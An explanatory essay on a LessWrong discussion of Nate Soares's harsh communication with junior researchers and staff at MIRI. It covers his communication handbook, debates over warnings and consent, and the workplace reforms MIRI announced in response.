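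### Offence and free expression

Another commenter feared that norms against hurting people's feelings would do more harm than good, because people could silence views they disliked by taking offence, even sincerely. This commenter preferred to develop a thick skin, and argued that if blunt people have to warn that they may hurt someone's feelings, people who object to a blunt tone should have to warn that they may silence someone. The commenter had once been offended by Soares in an online argument and later regretted letting his style distract from the substance.

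The philosopher Emily McTernan disagrees with part of this in the Harvard Gazette's *Why are you so offended* (2024). She argues that taking offence is "a move in the conversation" and that speakers have no right to a receptive audience. But she does see a threat to free speech when employers get involved, because people fear losing their jobs. This partly supports the commenter, since an employer could punish staff merely for causing offence. It also supports Soares's critics. He led MIRI for most of the team's project, and people who depend on a leader may keep quiet, as Kwa did, even when no rule forbids them to speak.

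*Lack of Social Grace Is an Epistemic Virtue*, a LessWrong essay in favour of bluntness, includes a story told by the physicist Richard Feynman. Niels Bohr, a far more eminent physicist, wanted to discuss his ideas with Feynman first because Feynman was the only one who wasn't afraid to tell him when they were crazy. The story is a good argument for letting junior people be blunt with senior ones, but a poor one for the reverse, because everyone else was too intimidated to disagree with Bohr.

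### Hiring tougher people and better managers

Another defence was that MIRI should avoid hiring people who are very sensitive to bluntness, and should hire managers who would keep researchers out of office problems. A sceptic joked that this would mean rejecting all but the toughest 1% of people, among whom it might be hard to find the other skills MIRI needed. The commenter who had reported that even very thick-skinned people left in tears thought they cried because they cared so much about the work, while many employees elsewhere would not cry because they are less invested in what their organisation does. If so, selecting for people who don't mind bluntness could leave MIRI with people who care less about the work.

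Someone else suspected instead that people related to Soares in an unusual way. Turner's case fits this, since he said he took the conversation harder because he had admired Soares. A general test of toughness might not identify people like him. Another commenter questioned why people should work on their sensitivity before, say, their fitness or driving, when nobody has time to fix everything.

Better management could have helped Brown, who did not report to Soares. Soares agreed that Brown's manager should have discussed with him how much initiative he could take and what he could buy. Better management would have helped Hebbar's team less, because they needed to talk with Soares about research and a manager could not keep them apart.

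### Were the ideas the real problem?

LessWrong user Thoth Hermes thought that Soares communicated well but was wrong about important things. Thoth Hermes argued that wrong ideas tend to sound badly explained, and that trying to defend them could make someone seem frustrated or distressed. Thoth Hermes considered this criticism more respectful, and added that if people blamed only Soares's personality, MIRI could replace him with someone who kept the same views and policies, including secrecy.

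In another discussion, Thoth Hermes used probability to argue that bad explanations count against a claim. The overall probability of a claim is a weighted average of its probability if someone explains it well and its probability if no one does. So if a good explanation makes the claim more likely, a bad one has to make it less likely. This is correct, but the effect may be tiny. An explanation can also fail because the subject is hard or the listener lacks the background. Kwa needed a year to get used to the sharp left turn, which suggests that unfamiliarity was part of the problem.

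Barnett remembered Soares as often fun and kind when they weren't discussing alignment. This fits the view of Thoth Hermes, but it fits Soares's account of despair equally well. Brown's experience is harder to explain this way, because the bicycle pump involved no disputed theory. Even if Soares was wrong about alignment, that would not show that he had to be harsh when he explained his views.

### Could the same feedback have hurt less?

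The main disagreement is about whether Soares could have said the same things less harshly. If he could, junior researchers could have had the benefits of his feedback without much of the pain, but if he couldn't, they had to choose between painful feedback and none.

Barnett thought Soares could have been just as honest while being less harsh. His view carries weight because he valued what he learned and agreed that the team's questions were often confused. Soares's own account also suggests that he could stay pessimistic while showing less frustration. He believed he had avoided repeating with Hebbar's team the mistakes he made with Turner, even though he had not become more optimistic about other people's research. Barnett remembered more bulldozing than Soares did, so the improvement may have been smaller than Soares thought.

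A commenter's first one-to-one meeting with Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, shows that someone with a similarly bleak view of alignment can give bad news kindly. Yudkowsky quickly helped the commenter see that their optimism about a project was misplaced, and the conversation was jovial and pleasant. But one meeting is much easier than a year of mentoring, and Kwa had heard that Yudkowsky also presents views as obvious when they are far from it.

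Soares has a better case when it comes to how much effort communicating differently would have taken him. He told Brown that gentler reactions did not seem emotionally realistic for someone like him, and Barnett could see that working with the team was taxing for him. If he had needed to hide every sign of despair, he might have refused to meet the team, and its members would have lost advice they valued. But he could have let people finish their questions and checked that he had understood them without seeming cheerful. These habits might even have saved him effort, because misunderstandings made him despair, and his despair made Kwa less willing to raise the objections that could have exposed them.

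## The norms proposed for mentors and what MIRI changed

Turner and Brown both wanted people to know what working with Soares was like before they agreed to it. Brown said he wasn't asking anyone to modify their personality. Turner thought people with unusual ways of talking should explain them beforehand and help the other person keep to their limits. Advance warning drew more argument than any other proposal in *Related Discussion from Thomas Kwa’s MIRI Research Experience*, partly because Soares had once seemed to accept it.

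### What Soares did about warnings

After their conversation in July 2022, Turner emailed Soares that he would not have agreed to talk if he had known what to expect. Soares replied that he should give his list of warnings to anyone who asked to discuss alignment ideas with him, not only to researchers he was about to work with. He called this obvious in hindsight and apologised for not having given Turner the warnings. Turner took the email as a commitment, and in the thread he accused Soares of breaking it.

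Soares answered that he had warned the next person. He said he had meant the email as a sensible thing to try from then on, not as a solemn duty to make sure that every warning happened. Turner thought this was a strange way to read an email that used the word "obvious" twice. Turner's reading is the more natural one, but Soares did act on the email. To help himself remember, he imagined several times that someone asked him for a chat and he told them to read some notes first. He also set himself the task of writing up his "flaws list", which he had previously only gone through aloud.

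This method worked only if Soares recognised that the situation called for it. When he hired Hebbar, an older habit prompted him to go through the list. Nothing prompted him to do so with Hebbar's own hires, because they gradually began joining calls, one at a time. Soares had also had some technical conversations with Kwa, the first of them to join, and assumed that Kwa already knew his style. In the thread, he agreed that he himself should have warned the hires about bulldozing.

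Even the warning to Hebbar is uncertain. Soares recalled listing his frustration as one of the drawbacks, and Hebbar saying he wasn't too worried. Hebbar faintly remembered this, but he had probably had the same exchange about burnout at MIRI with several other people and couldn't tell whether the memory was real. Turner first wrote that Soares had warned none of the hires he asked about. He corrected this once Hebbar thought he had probably been warned, but maintained that remarks a person could forget were not enough. Hebbar may have had little reason to dwell on them, since he considered himself robust and upbeat, but nobody can check afterwards what someone heard in a spoken warning.

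### The communication handbook

Soares's written list became the communication handbook, a guide to talking with him. He was drafting it by 30 November 2022, when a friend of his told Kwa about it, and he let the friend share the parts he was happier with. He worked on it again in early January 2023, finished it around 22 February and probably posted it on his website around then. Barnett remembered the team getting the guide after its first in-person meetings in December. One commenter from the team first said Soares had sent it, but later clarified that someone who knew him had sent it after the team asked for tips. Hebbar, Barnett and Kwa had started in September, so the handbook came too late to help them decide whether to join.

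Soares considered two parts of it critical. The first describes his failure modes under twelve headings. Several concern anger, such as frustration, lashing out and retaliation. Several others concern a low opinion of the other person or their ideas, such as condescension, disdain and dismissal. The list also includes harshness and tunnel vision. The second part lists things the other person can ask for, including a different format for the conversation. Soares found that changing format seemed to help when he noticed his frustration building and suggested the change himself. Lying on the floor in a funny hat while the other person stood, which was a friend's idea, worked better still, perhaps because it is hard to feel steamrollered by someone in that position.

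Readers disagreed about how well the handbook prepared people. One commenter found it endearing and full of clear self-reflection. Another asked where it described the behaviour Brown had reported, and was told that headings such as "lashing out" and "tunnel vision" covered it. Someone who had talked with Soares a little wrote that the guide didn't match how the conversations felt. Even an accurate heading may not tell a newcomer how often the behaviour happens or how bad it gets.

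The commenter who pointed to the headings thought a better version would be shorter and more concrete, describing some of Soares's best and worst conversations and a typical one. It might also give the number of people who had told him that talking with him changed their lives for the better, and the number who had felt so hurt that they wanted to avoid him indefinitely. A junior researcher would learn much more from this than from a list of faults, though the commenter had never heard of anyone writing such a document.

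Others were suspicious of the guide itself. One suggested that Soares's standing may have let him publish a guide to his habits, when most difficult people would have had to change theirs. Another noted that Soares had never asked employees for guides to themselves. A commenter who disagreed thought these critics were asking too much, because plenty of companies have intense managers and the commenter knew of none that had a guide.

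### Whether warnings work

Soares came to doubt that the handbook had much effect. Nobody on Hebbar's team or in a separate series of conversations that January asked for one of the formats on offer. After that, he thought it less important to make sure people had the handbook. Two later hires told him they had read it, and he considered that enough warning, especially since neither was joining to do research with him. He then had difficulties of the despairing kind with one of them, which made him somewhat less confident.

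He also gave an everyday example. If he walks past a whiteboard and two people ask what he thinks of a technical question, he could first warn them that his frustration or despair might be unpleasant. He didn't believe anyone would then say no. At most, he thought, the warning might make them feel better if the conversation went badly.

Soares thought he and Turner were judging warnings by different standards. Soares saw them as one technique among several, worth keeping if conversations visibly improved, and he suspected that Turner considered them an obligation even if nothing improved. He was partly right, since Turner did write that people have a right to make informed decisions. But Turner also predicted that warnings would have a practical effect, since people who knew what to expect would start saying no. Turner himself would probably have declined the July conversation, or at least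 left sooner, and Brown wrote that he would have turned down the job. Hebbar and Gillen, who minded less, could still have worked with Soares.

The unused formats are not evidence against this prediction. Soares counted requests from people already talking to him, whereas Turner's warning is meant to reach people earlier, when they might still decide to stay away. Those who stay away may never contact Soares, so he would not notice them. The lack of requests also does not show that nobody wanted the formats, since asking for one means telling a senior and visibly unhappy person that the conversation is going badly. Barnett, who had wanted a warning so that the team could prepare, would also have liked an explicit agreement about the new norms and some acknowledgement that they were not standard.

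The whiteboard example is still a fair objection to warning everyone about everything, because a formal notice before a low-stakes, two-minute answer is a nuisance. Much more is at stake in a first long conversation about someone's own research, or at the start of a job, and one warning there takes almost no effort. Soares was not yet convinced that he owed people warnings, but he said the thread had moved him in that direction.

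### Consent from someone who depends on the mentor

Barnett thought it was hard to see how bad or sad the difficulty was "until you're in it". If so, a person can read an accurate warning and agree to go ahead without understanding how bad it will be. Turner noted that many people, himself included, are not good at leaving a conversation once it starts to feel bad, and someone who has already put up with half of it may stay for the rest.

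Dependence makes leaving harder, and the commenter who would reward insight thirty times as much as they would punish rudeness thought it was unacceptable for an organisation to make people dependent and then start demoralising them. It might do this by paying them largely in shares they do not own yet, or by working them so hard that they lose touch with outside friends and opportunities. Nobody accused MIRI of planning anything like this, but Hebbar's team did depend on Soares, because they had come to learn his view of alignment. Barnett thought Soares had assumed from the team's repeated requests for meetings that they were fine with the communication difficulties, but they could have kept asking simply because they had nobody else to ask.

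A junior researcher's initial agreement means little unless they can withdraw it later. That requires a trial period short enough that leaving is easy, and another supervisor they can move to without losing their salary. Talking beforehand with people who have worked with the mentor, including some who left, also helps because they can describe what a written list of faults leaves out. Barnett was unsure how to reconcile unusual norms with differences in power. He did not want strict rules to stop people like Soares from sharing what they know, but he wanted those who learned from them to be fully informed.

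### Rules for outbursts and office work

Steinhardt proposed a rule that did not depend on warnings. If Soares yelled at a staff member, that person would stop doing operations work for him until he apologised and credibly committed to being more courteous. MIRI could also let staff decide whether to keep working for him after an outburst, as long as they could really refuse. The burden would then fall on Soares, and Steinhardt thought it would usually be small, since pumping up your own tyres is less of a burden than having your day ruined. Steinhardt added that if MIRI wanted other people to bear large burdens for Soares's convenience, it should hire someone specifically to repair the damage.

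The rule suits office chores, because Soares could do them himself and would notice if they stopped being done for him. It would have to cover more than yelling, since Brown described hostility that fell short of yelling. Someone other than the staff member would also have to enforce it, because a contractor is unlikely to withhold services from the head of the organisation. The rule works much less well for research mentoring, where the junior person is the one receiving help. A team that withdrew from Soares would lose the advice it came for, while Soares, a reluctant mentor, would get his time back.

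Several people wanted a manager to stand between Soares and the operations staff. In Brown's version, both men would have gone to Brown's manager instead of to each other, Brown with questions about tyres and Soares when he wanted a lunch order explained. It mattered that the rule applied to Soares too, because he had objected that Brown did not report to him, yet by Brown's account he sometimes came to Brown directly and angrily to ask why the office had ordered from a restaurant he disliked or where the soy sauce was.

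Another suggestion was to come back to a conversation after cooling down. Soares said he already did this, with partial success. He had also read a book on nonviolent communication, a method in which speakers describe their feelings and needs without assigning blame. He thought that announcing "I'm feeling frustrated" on his way out of the kitchen would have been better than the outburst Brown got. Returning later is probably the easiest of these norms to keep, because people don't have to do it when they are angriest. With a research team that saw him one week in six, though, he would have had to return within the same week.

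Other commenters thought the duty to warn belonged to the employer. One argued that whoever decided Soares should work at MIRI should warn new staff or make sure that someone else did. Brown likewise thought the most realistic remedy was to add a warning to MIRI's recruitment checklist. His own experience shows how an informal system can fail. He spent more than a week training his successor, but the only warning he gave was a joke about how angry Soares would get if an item was missing from the lunch order. Years later, Brown phoned him to apologise. The successor appreciated the call but did not feel that Brown had failed him.

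Soares had already asked Bourgon to consider a policy of giving every new employee who might interact with him a list of warnings and notes. He was not convinced that he owed them such warnings, so he wanted MIRI to reach its own conclusion.

### The reforms MIRI announced

Lisa Thiergart, MIRI's new research manager, answered for MIRI in the thread, probably before the end of 2023. She wrote that she had joined earlier that year partly because she and others believed MIRI could do better on this, and she thanked Brown and Turner. She said MIRI did not think Soares's exceptional skills excused his behaviour, but still wanted his contributions. She also thought he cared deeply about his colleagues and that the communication problems had other causes.

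Soares had already stopped managing anyone, and new research staff would by default report to Thiergart and would not need to interact with Soares.

Other measures would apply only if somebody worked with Soares again. If he wanted to manage researchers, candidates would first go through what Thiergart called a "rigorous consent process". Before deciding, they would see reports like those in the thread, read the handbook and talk with staff who had worked with him. New staff working with him could start with a trial period. If problems arose, MIRI would support them, possibly with a different manager, a designated person to talk to, a severance agreement or sessions with a licensed therapist.

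MIRI was also considering having Soares and each new colleague discuss communication norms with a therapist moderating. It was unsure how well this would work and meant to try it out. It planned to draft a communications policy for all staff, including Soares. Thiergart expected the policy to be vague, but hoped that people would find it easier to raise a problem if they could point to a clause in it.

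These measures go well beyond the handbook. Former colleagues can tell a candidate what Soares might not notice about himself, and candidates no longer depend on him remembering to warn them. The trial period, the alternative manager and the severance agreement all make it easier to leave, which matters most for a junior researcher's consent. Brown had already written that he was glad of some effort, though late, to give people the warning he had wanted.

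MIRI's reforms leave gaps. The consent process is for researchers whom Soares sets out to manage, and he never thought of himself as managing Hebbar's hires. A similar group could gradually begin working with him without anyone starting the process, unless Thiergart's position as default manager prevented it. Turner was not a MIRI employee, so the reforms would not have covered his conversation. Thiergart did not announce a rule like Steinhardt's or say what would happen to Soares if he broke the communications policy.

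### After 2023

MIRI soon had fewer occasions to use the new procedures. In a strategy update published after Bourgon's appointment, MIRI set out three objectives: an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans, communication with a broad public, and research. It expected the first two to take priority over research because it doubted alignment research would succeed in time. Thiergart disagreed in a footnote. She thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term and wanted more staff for empirical work.

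MIRI still planned to expand its research team, so the change of priorities did not by itself end the need for mentors. Soares's own views probably mattered more. According to the update, he and Yudkowsky believed that people are not yet intelligent enough to attempt technical alignment and should enhance human cognition first, which gave him little reason to take on new researchers. He had already said in the thread that he was not seeking new collaborators. Juniors who don't work with him avoid his harsh feedback, but MIRI can't learn from their absence whether informed choice and trial periods would protect those who do.

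Soares turned to speaking with officials and the public. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he urged people who worry about AI to say so plainly. He described dinners with elected officials and early readers' warm reception of his forthcoming book with Yudkowsky. In a footnote, he explained that by courage he meant naming the real problem, and that there are "loads of ways" to do this politely. This is close to what Barnett had wanted from him as a mentor, which was the same content with less pain. However, the advice is about persuading strangers, and is little evidence of how Soares treats a junior colleague whose questions make him despair.

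After leaving MIRI, Thiergart wrote that people had a long history of difficult, unpleasant and sometimes harmful experiences with Soares, and that anyone thinking of working with him or taking his advice on communication should know about it. She had learned of most of the cases as research manager, and all the cases she knew of arose in professional settings. She was better placed to know about them than most people in the thread, and she had earlier taken care to be fair to him. Her comment supports Turner's claim that there was a pattern, but she didn't say how many cases there were or when they happened, so it doesn't show whether any came after the reforms.
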